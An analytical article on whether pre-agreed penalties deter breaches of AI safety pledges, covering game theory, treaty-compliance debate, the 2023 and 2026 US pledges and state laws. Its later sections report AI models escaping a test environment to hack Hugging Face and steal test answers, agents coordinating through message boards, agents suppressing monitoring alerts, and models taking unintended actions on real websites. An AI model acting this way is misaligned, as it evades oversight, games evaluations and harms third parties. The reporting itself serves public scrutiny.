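# Penalties agreed in advance for breaking AI safety pledges: do they deter breaches or damage cooperation?

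## Promises, penalties and the disagreement over combining them

An AI safety pledge is a voluntary public promise by a company or state to follow some safety practice, such as testing a new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Developers and governments have made many such pledges since 2023, up to the White House accord of 2026, but almost none specify a consequence for breaking them. One proposed remedy is a pre-committed penalty, which the parties accept when they make the pledge. It might be a fine, a forfeited deposit or, between states, a trade embargo. Researchers who study crime, treaties and industrial competition have argued for decades about whether such penalties help, as well as how large they should be. Some think that a promise without a penalty rewards whoever cheats, while others think that the penalty itself damages the cooperation it is meant to protect.

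### Why a developer would skip a test it promised to run

Suppose two rival AI developers, A and B, each promise to run the same three-month safety test before releasing a model. If both run the test, each earns 300. If both skip it, each earns 200, because neither gets ahead and both sell a product that may fail in public. If only one skips it, that developer reaches the market first and earns 400, while the other earns 100. Skipping the test therefore raises A's earnings from 300 to 400 if B runs it, and from 100 to 200 if B skips it, so A gains 100 by breaking its promise either way. The same is true for B, so both skip the test and earn 200 each when they could have earned 300. The numbers are invented, but the structure is the familiar prisoner's dilemma from game theory.

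Models of AI competition often have this structure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe, and treats underinvestment in safety as a well-known mechanism. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play such a race in pairs. In each round, participants chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race ran for at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of stopping after each. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) notes that the unsafe move in this game has a higher payoff in every round, whatever the rival does. Its drawback comes only at the end, as a risk of a ruinous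 setback that grows with the share of unsafe moves.

The experimenters set the ceiling on that risk at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Raising it from 60 to 90 made no detectable difference to how often people chose unsafe development. People were more likely to choose it when their rival had just done so and, on somewhat weaker evidence, when they had fallen behind. Those two findings come from exploratory analysis, done after the preregistered hypotheses had failed, and the risk in the game was an accident, not a punishment. Still, the findings suggest that a believable penalty would lower A's gain from skipping the test and give B less reason to skip it out of fear of A.

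The AI developer Anthropic reasoned along these lines in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic wrote in its new policy that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, nevertheless doubts that the prisoner's dilemma describes the present race. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If such a company would rather race even when everyone else holds back, it has no reason to sign a pledge, so a penalty clause would not apply to it.

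### Agreed penalties, improvised penalties and laws

A breach is any failure to do what the pledge requires, deliberate or not. Even without an agreed penalty, B can retaliate when it learns that A skipped the test by skipping its own, complaining to the government or excluding A from a joint research project. But B has to choose its response after the breach, when A can dispute what the promise meant and retaliating also hurts B. If they agree on a penalty in advance, they decide what triggers it and how severe it is while both still want the agreement.

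A penalty agreed in advance does not always settle who will carry it out. Even a written penalty may first need a fresh political decision, and governments disagreed sharply over whether the Geneva Protocol of 1924 should remove that step. A penalty's credibility is how far the parties believe it would be carried out. A pledge to pause, such as Anthropic's, does not count as a penalty agreed in advance, however much the company would lose by pausing, because pausing was what it had promised to do and the policy set no further consequence for breaking that promise.

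Laws differ from both kinds of penalty. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, distinguished obligations that people enter by contract, explicit or implicit, from rules that an authority sets unilaterally. A law requiring the safety test would bind A, B and a third developer that had promised nothing, whereas a penalty in a pledge binds only those who accept it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled a race in which either the partner that kept its promise or an outside institution slows down a developer that commits to safety and then cheats. A developer that openly declines to commit goes unpunished. Han and colleagues consider this an advantage because punishing all risk-taking would also discourage risks worth taking.

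A penalty may affect two things that parties to a voluntary pledge can withhold. One is participation, meaning who joins and how demanding a pledge they are willing to make. The other is openness, meaning their willingness to disclose incidents, capabilities and doubts and to admit inspectors or auditors.

### How large the penalty has to be

The arithmetic of deterrence comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an essay from 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Stigler gave the simplest version: a fine of $1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters, to a first approximation, like a certain loss of $100. For pledges it helps to split the chance of punishment in two, because finding a breach and acting on it are different tasks and often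 fall to different bodies. The deterrence condition is then

p × q × F > G

where p is the chance that the others detect the breach, q the chance that they punish a breach they have detected, F the size of the penalty and G the gain from the breach.

Developer A gained 100 by skipping the test, so G = 100. Let p = 0.5 and q = 0.4. A developer that cheats then has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 probability of paying the penalty, so F must exceed 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500. A penalty of 100, equal to the gain, would create an expected loss of only 20.

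Now suppose that a heavier penalty makes A hide more by keeping fewer records, admitting fewer auditors and telling its staff less, so that p falls to 0.2. The chance of paying drops to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and F must exceed 1,250 to deter cheating. Raising the penalty can therefore backfire. With p at 0.5, a penalty of 600 deters A because the expected loss is 120. If raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers p to 0.2, the expected loss falls to 80 and A gains by cheating. These figures are illustrative; nobody has measured p or q for an AI pledge.

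Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that when offenders spend effort on escaping detection, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) applied the idea to price-fixing cartels and found that a higher fine can raise the overcharge, although one would expect it to reduce the number of cartels. In their model, this happens only where a leniency programme is in force. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* likewise describes conditions in which harsher punishment deters less, because the chance of detection and the fine do not move independently. These theoretical results about particular kinds of offender show that the chance of detection can fall when the fine rises, but they do not establish whether it would fall far enough among AI developers to matter.

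In the simple formula, doubling the probability of punishment, p, has the same effect as doubling the penalty, F. Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of punishment matters more than its size, but said that none of the prominent theories of crime explained why. Stigler also warned that a thief who loses a hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000. By the same reasoning, a flat penalty for any breach gives a developer that has already skipped one test little reason to run the others.

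Enforcers also make mistakes, which can discourage parties from signing. Suppose an honest party has a 2 per cent chance of paying the penalty by error. Cheating then raises the chance of paying from 2 per cent to 20 per cent. Only this 18-point difference deters cheating, so F must exceed about 556. After the fall in p, the difference shrinks to 6 points and F must exceed about 1,667. An honest party's expected loss rises from about 11 to about 33, which it can avoid by not signing.

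*The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, an amateur model from mid-2026, expresses this as a range of workable fines. Below the range, secret cheating is more attractive than compliance, and above it, staying out is more attractive than honest membership. With the model's illustrative values, on a scale where compliance costs 0.20, the range runs from about 1.02 to 4.67. Better detection deters cheats without putting off honest members, as long as it does not also produce more false findings. The author reports no formal training in game theory, but the algebra is easy to check. The model's main omission is the hiding described above, because it holds detection fixed as the fine rises.

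### The case for penalties and the case against

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made the classic case for penalties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. They accepted that states mostly keep their treaties and that few treaties rely on punishment, but they argued that states mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Inferring from this record that enforcement is unnecessary is like judging school orchestras by their wrong notes without considering how hard the pieces were. The need for enforcement depends on a treaty's depth, which is the distance between what it requires and what its members would otherwise have done. As depth grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating, and the punishment must grow too, so that a violator loses at least as much as it would gain by cheating.

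They illustrated this with two states that each start from a tariff of 100 per cent and punish cheating by suspending the treaty. A two-period suspension is enough to support a 5 per cent cut in tariffs. A cut of about 37 per cent needs a permanent suspension, and no suspension can support a deeper cut. So penalties can support only limited cooperation, at least where the only penalty is to stop cooperating.

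The same argument implies that AI pledges without penalties will hold only until keeping them requires a sacrifice. Karnofsky argued in a 2024 piece for the Carnegie Endowment that voluntary pledges would probably not restrain companies once large profits were in reach, and that regulation would have to back the pledges. After Anthropic changed its policy, a reader commenting on LessWrong about *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes.

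In *On Compliance* (1993), the best-known statement of the opposing position, Chayes and Chayes argued that breaches often involve no decision to cheat. Treaties are ambiguous, governments lack the capacity to do what they promised, and circumstances change. A penalty does little about any of these problems, and a developer that misread a vaguely worded testing pledge would face the same penalty as one that lied. They also argued that sanctions are rarely used because they are "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy". Retaliation can provoke more retaliation and drive away a partner whose help the others will need later. This school prefers clearer rules, technical and financial help, and transparency. According to Downs's summary in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, it considers formal enforcement provisions almost irrelevant. Demanding a penalty may also signal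 to a partner that the others are preparing for it to cheat.

Critics who argue that penalties discourage disclosure can cite a first-hand account from inside an AI company. Under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds could have obliged the company to pause. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked those capabilities, but did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. This account comes from one person, who had pushed for the policy change, and it concerns the burden of keeping a pledge rather than a penalty for breaking one. It is still relevant to penalties, because any serious consequence of an admission gives a company a reason not to make it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund largely accepted the company's reasons for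 the change and preferred candour to promises that nobody would keep. They also noted that some observers had lost trust in Anthropic's commitments as a result of the change.

Both camps want breaches to come to light. Chayes and Chayes held that a high chance of discovery deters a deliberate violator whatever the prospect of sanctions, because it reduces what the violator can expect to gain. The camps disagree about what should follow discovery, and much of that disagreement depends on how many breaches are deliberate. General statistics will not settle this because, as Chayes and Chayes conceded, nobody can verify the overall level of compliance with treaties. They called their own belief in a propensity to comply an assumption.

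### Four things to watch in each case

Particular cases offer better evidence, provided one considers four things together: breaches, participation, openness, and whether anyone applied the penalty when a breach came to light. Each is misleading on its own. A pledge with no known breaches may have deterred them, required nothing difficult, or led its members to conceal them. Wide participation is easy to get for an undemanding pledge. A sudden rise in reported incidents can reflect growing danger or growing candour. A penalty that nobody ever applied may have been so credible that no party tested it, or so implausible that several parties broke the pledge and got away with it.

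## AI safety pledges that name no penalty, from 2023 to the White House accord of 2026

None of the main joint AI pledges sets a penalty, so their record shows what happens to breaches, participation and openness without one. The newest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns the developer xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. In the accord, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026).

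### The accord of September 2026

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes the accord's four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most capable models. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then make its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

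The 2026 White House accord is weakly worded. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a critique in Homeland Security Newswire, was written by someone who negotiated security agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's central sentence begins "we believe each company should implement", and a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should" because nobody could prove such a sentence false. "Will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly and work out standards. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI regulation quoted in Nautilus's *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, pointed out that the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" and offers no way to measure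 them. A penalty clause added to this wording would be hard to apply because the parties could not agree on what counted as a breach.

PYMNTS noted that the 2026 White House accord carries no penalties and does not oblige companies to publish their audit results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism among the announcements.

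The accord's lack of a duty to publish audit findings matters almost as much as its lack of a penalty. An auditor's findings go to the board of the company it audits. If developer A skips a test and its auditor notices, A's directors find out, but developer B, the party with a reason to object, does not. Two months after signing, OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

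*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the accord and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed, even though the accord asked for little. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the signatories were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. To that extent the accord is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, and good compliance with it would not show that companies keep promises that go against their interests.

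The administration has since made parts of the accord more definite. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it met the six companies, which agreed to deadlines that Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is less firm. The companies "will aim to" have them meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

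These dates make some failures easy to see, such as a company having no auditor on 1 January, but meeting them shows much less about safety. The commitments remain voluntary, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and a company could hire an auditor on time but show it very little. Neither deadline had arrived by early December, so the accord, unlike its predecessors, has no compliance record yet.

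### How companies scored on the promises of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models by simulated attack (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and report publicly on what their models could do. Fortune (2023) observed that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

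The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was also narrow in scope. Where it mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than anything then released. A company slightly behind the leader could have kept releasing models without the testing promise ever applying. The September version measured models against the company's own most advanced model instead.

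Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately made all 480 judgements and agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

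The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13.3 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The commitments differed even more than the companies did:

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
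| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | 10 |

In the table's watermarking average, half the companies got credit without doing anything because they made no audio or image models. The other eight averaged 83.9 per cent. For model weights, the table gives 23 per cent but the paper's abstract gives 17. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the introduction but gets full marks in the results table.

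A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and a developer may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The study therefore measures openness better than compliance. It also has no baseline, so it cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. This difference fits the view that companies keep unenforced promises when doing so is easy, but it fits equally well with companies sharing information privately without publicizing it.

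The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. Reputation might explain the gap, because leading developers attract the most scrutiny. But they also have the largest safety staffs, and the commitments suited their business better than that of a firm like Salesforce.

Wang and colleagues mainly blamed the design: the wording was vague, the same text went to companies in very different businesses, and nobody set up a way to monitor what the companies did. They recommended precise wording and regular public reports. The 2026 accord adds an outside auditor, which partly addresses the lack of monitoring, but it leaves out the public reports.

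Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Seven of them had not signed the White House commitments, including Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. The central commitment was for each company to write a safety framework explaining how it will identify and manage severe risks. Wildeford recorded in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had frameworks and Google DeepMind had updated its own. So companies produced visible frameworks without the threat of a penalty. Keeping to a framework is harder than producing one, and each company wrote its own and could rewrite it.

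### Revising a promise instead of breaking it

An early example is Google's pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, which it made after employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a military contract. In early 2025, citing competition and a more complicated geopolitical landscape, Google deleted the pledge, so later weapons work would not break it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pausing if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy and removed that promise. The new version separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and put more emphasis on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

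Anthropic's main reason, quoted earlier, was that a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace. In 2023 it had also hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and that governments would turn them into law. Several companies adopted frameworks, but no federal law followed. Anthropic was therefore the only company bound by a rule meant for an industry in which every company would be bound.

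The timing of Anthropic's revision strengthens the critics' objection that a promise is not binding if its maker can rewrite it. A promise to pause requires nothing of a company while its safeguards are adequate. It begins to matter when pausing would mean falling behind, and Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for dropping the promise. Even if the revision was the more candid course, as Williams and Freund thought, it showed outsiders how little the earlier wording had guaranteed.

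A penalty for breach would not have affected the outcome, because Anthropic changed the rule without having broken it. To cover such a case, the parties would have to penalize withdrawal as well, require long notice, or let one party weaken the terms only with the others' consent. A consent requirement cannot apply to a policy that a company adopts on its own, because there are no other parties. Any of these measures would also make signing riskier for a company that cannot foresee how burdensome the pledge will be in three years, so pledges might become more reliable but attract fewer signatories.

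### Consequences that nobody agreed in advance

Breaking a pledge that names no penalty can still have consequences. Wildeford argues that a company making a public promise knows that the government and the public are watching, and that backsliding can bring outrage and official action, though he adds that this depends on people paying attention. The evidence that such pressure works is thin and differs by source.

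Employees have won promises more often than they have enforced them. Protests at Google in 2018 led to the weapons pledge, but Google later dismissed employees who protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and then dropped the pledge. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic to make his concerns public, which prompted a series of public warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and committed his company to embedded outside evaluators, according to Nautilus. But OpenAI did not heed staff concerns about cybersecurity for months before its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Duball, who cites reporting in the *New York Times*.

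The case that customers and investors punish broken pledges is weaker still. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) notes that Anthropic markets itself as the ethical choice. It should therefore have more to lose from a discredited promise than a rival with no such image. Yet seven months after revising its policy, the company had published a prospectus for a public share offering. The revision evidently did not shut it out of the capital markets, though it may have harmed the company in ways that nobody can see. The prospectus did warn investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", but over harm done by its products, not over a broken pledge.

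Courts could in effect attach a penalty to a pledge that names none. When judges decide whether a company has been negligent, they often look at what similar companies do, so a practice that begins as a pledge can become the standard of reasonable care. Wildeford counts this as an advantage of voluntary commitments. However, it reaches only some breaches, because somebody has to suffer damage and sue. A developer that skips a test and has no accident pays nothing. A company whose lawyers see the legal risk also has a reason to keep its promises vague.

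In 2023 the government openly threatened legislation. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced that an executive order and a push for bipartisan legislation would follow. In 2026 the president who signed the accord opposes new federal AI legislation and Congress is deadlocked, so state laws and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry are the more immediate legal risks.

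The government can still improvise a response when a pledge names no penalty. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force took its first "action" in October, after an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The accord's first layer is meant to prevent this kind of unintended access to outside systems. But Anthropic could not have known from the accord how the government would respond, or whether it would treat a rival the same way. An uncertain response may frighten a company as much as a fixed penalty would, but it does not assure the company that everyone else faces the same consequences.

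### Reasons to leave the penalty out

The clearest advantage of naming no penalty is speed. The accord grew out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, and six companies had signed it about a week later. Bargaining over fines, proof and appeals would have taken longer. Yoshino and Lemos, who sit on the board that Meta created to review its content decisions, agree with Amodei that legislation is slow and that self-governance is less forceful but more nimble. But they propose overseers who would be independent of the company, with secure funding and the power to make decisions that bind it.

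Supporters also expect a pledge without penalties to attract more members, and the record partly supports this. The 2023 commitments grew from seven signatories to 16, and the Seoul pledge brought in companies from several countries whose governments had no common AI law. The 2026 accord has six signatories, all American. Since none of the three carried a penalty, comparing them shows that membership can shrink for reasons other than penalties, but not how many companies a penalty would have driven away.

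The third argument is that nobody yet knows which safety practices work, and a law that requires the wrong ones is hard to undo. Wildeford compares AI with early aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily and regulators later built binding rules on those that proved workable. A heavy penalty at the experimental stage would punish companies for trying practices that failed, and would encourage them to promise only what they were sure they could achieve. He doubts that the comparison holds for long, because aviation had decades to make the transition, AI capabilities are advancing much faster, and a bad enough failure might leave no chance to learn from it.

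The argument holds only if voluntary commitments lead to binding rules. In 2023 the companies intended their commitments to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. President Biden issued a binding executive order on AI, but his successor rescinded it, while the voluntary commitments formally stayed in place. The 2026 accord again put off codification, stating only that "over time, it may make sense".

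## Laws that punish AI developers for breaking their own published safety rules

While the federal government put off turning AI pledges into law, California and New York passed laws that let developers write their own safety rules but require them to publish those rules. The state can seek a fine if a developer breaks its rules or misdescribes them. Legislators do not have to decide which safety tests work, and the state does not have to prove that a model is dangerous, only that the company's conduct did not match its published rules. The weakness is that developers decide how much to promise.

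### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

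A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime while unsupervised, or evading control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using the developer's models internally. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years.

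A company can be penalised for not publishing or sending a required document, not reporting a critical safety incident, not following its own framework, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, but the Act has no such exemption for departing from the framework. Only the state attorney general can sue, and a court can impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

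A $1 million penalty is small for the companies concerned. A developer just above the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day. Under the deterrence condition, the penalty would not deter a breach worth more than $1 million to the developer, even if detection and punishment were certain. But the Act does not explain how to count violations, so a failure repeated across several models might cost more. A public lawsuit could also harm the developer beyond the fine.

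California's legislators had considered stronger rules. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 originally required audits too, starting in 2030. Amendments meant to address opposition removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The pressures that make voluntary pledges shallow also weakened this enforceable law.

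### The hack that nobody had to report

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that the models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

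SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside an evaluation designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the hack arguably did not qualify, mainly because of the requirement about catastrophic risk. A state official agreed at a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

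OpenAI therefore chose how much to reveal. It let investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. Even within these limits, they learned that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack.

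OpenAI had not supported SB 53 before Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that on 21 August, with only ten days left in the legislative session, the company asked California to extend the Act to models still in training or evaluation. Two laws from that session deal with auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, who must meet independence and record-keeping rules from 2029. As described there, neither law obliges a frontier developer to hire an auditor. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) calls the first US law to require third-party safety auditors.

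### New York's version and the European one

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk explains that, like SB 53, it makes large developers publish safety frameworks and follow them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

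New York gives developers less time than California to report incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* puts the deadline at 72 hours and notes that the final Act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protection of earlier drafts. The Act defines a reportable incident the same way California does, so the shorter deadline would not have settled whether OpenAI had to report the hack. New York's Department of Financial Services could eventually matter more than the deadline, because Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the department has broad power to make rules as well as enforce them. In California, the amendments to SB 53 removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

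The European Union began with legal duties and added a voluntary code. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Under its safety chapter, each signatory agrees to write a safety framework, follow it and give it to the Commission's AI Office.

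A signatory to the code can show more simply that it complies with the Act, and the Commission takes the signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine these providers. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

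The European fine punishes breaches of the Act, and departing from the code is not in itself an offence. An honest developer can avoid the risk of being punished by mistake under a pledge by not signing it. Refusing to sign the European code does not remove that risk, so the fine does not discourage signing in the same way. A developer could still avoid the Act's duties by keeping its models off the European market.

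### When a broken promise counts as deception

A company can face legal action over a false safety promise even where no AI law applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. In general, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a developer advertises that outsiders test every model when they do not, the false statement is the offence. A promise about the future is harder to punish, because a company that sincerely planned a test and later dropped it may not have deceived anyone. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates it.

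States have already invoked consumer protection laws against OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida's suit in June included claims of deceptive trade practices over ChatGPT. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter after the Hugging Face hack that its conduct may have violated these laws.

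California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state's two claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, not on SB 53's penalty provision. The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It would take 400 proven violations to match SB 53's maximum penalty for one, but the court order and the loss of profits could cost far more than either penalty. An OpenAI spokesperson said in Associated Press' *California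 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The FTC's inquiry covers Anthropic as well as OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that it began in the summer of 2026 and that the agency acknowledged it about two weeks before confirming the subpoenas, which PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* dates to 14 October. Over the same months, the companies disclosed a series of incidents and California pursued its own investigation:

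| 2026 | Company disclosures | Official steps |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI: its models hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta: similar breakouts, days later | FTC inquiry begins during the summer |
| August | OpenAI: the models in the July hack had collaborated through message boards | California announces a formal investigation |
| Late September | OpenAI: its agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau | California subpoenas OpenAI; around the end of the month, the FTC acknowledges its inquiry |
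| Early October | OpenAI: agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Anthropic: Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them governmental | |
| 14 October | | FTC subpoenas both companies |
| 16 November | | California sues OpenAI |

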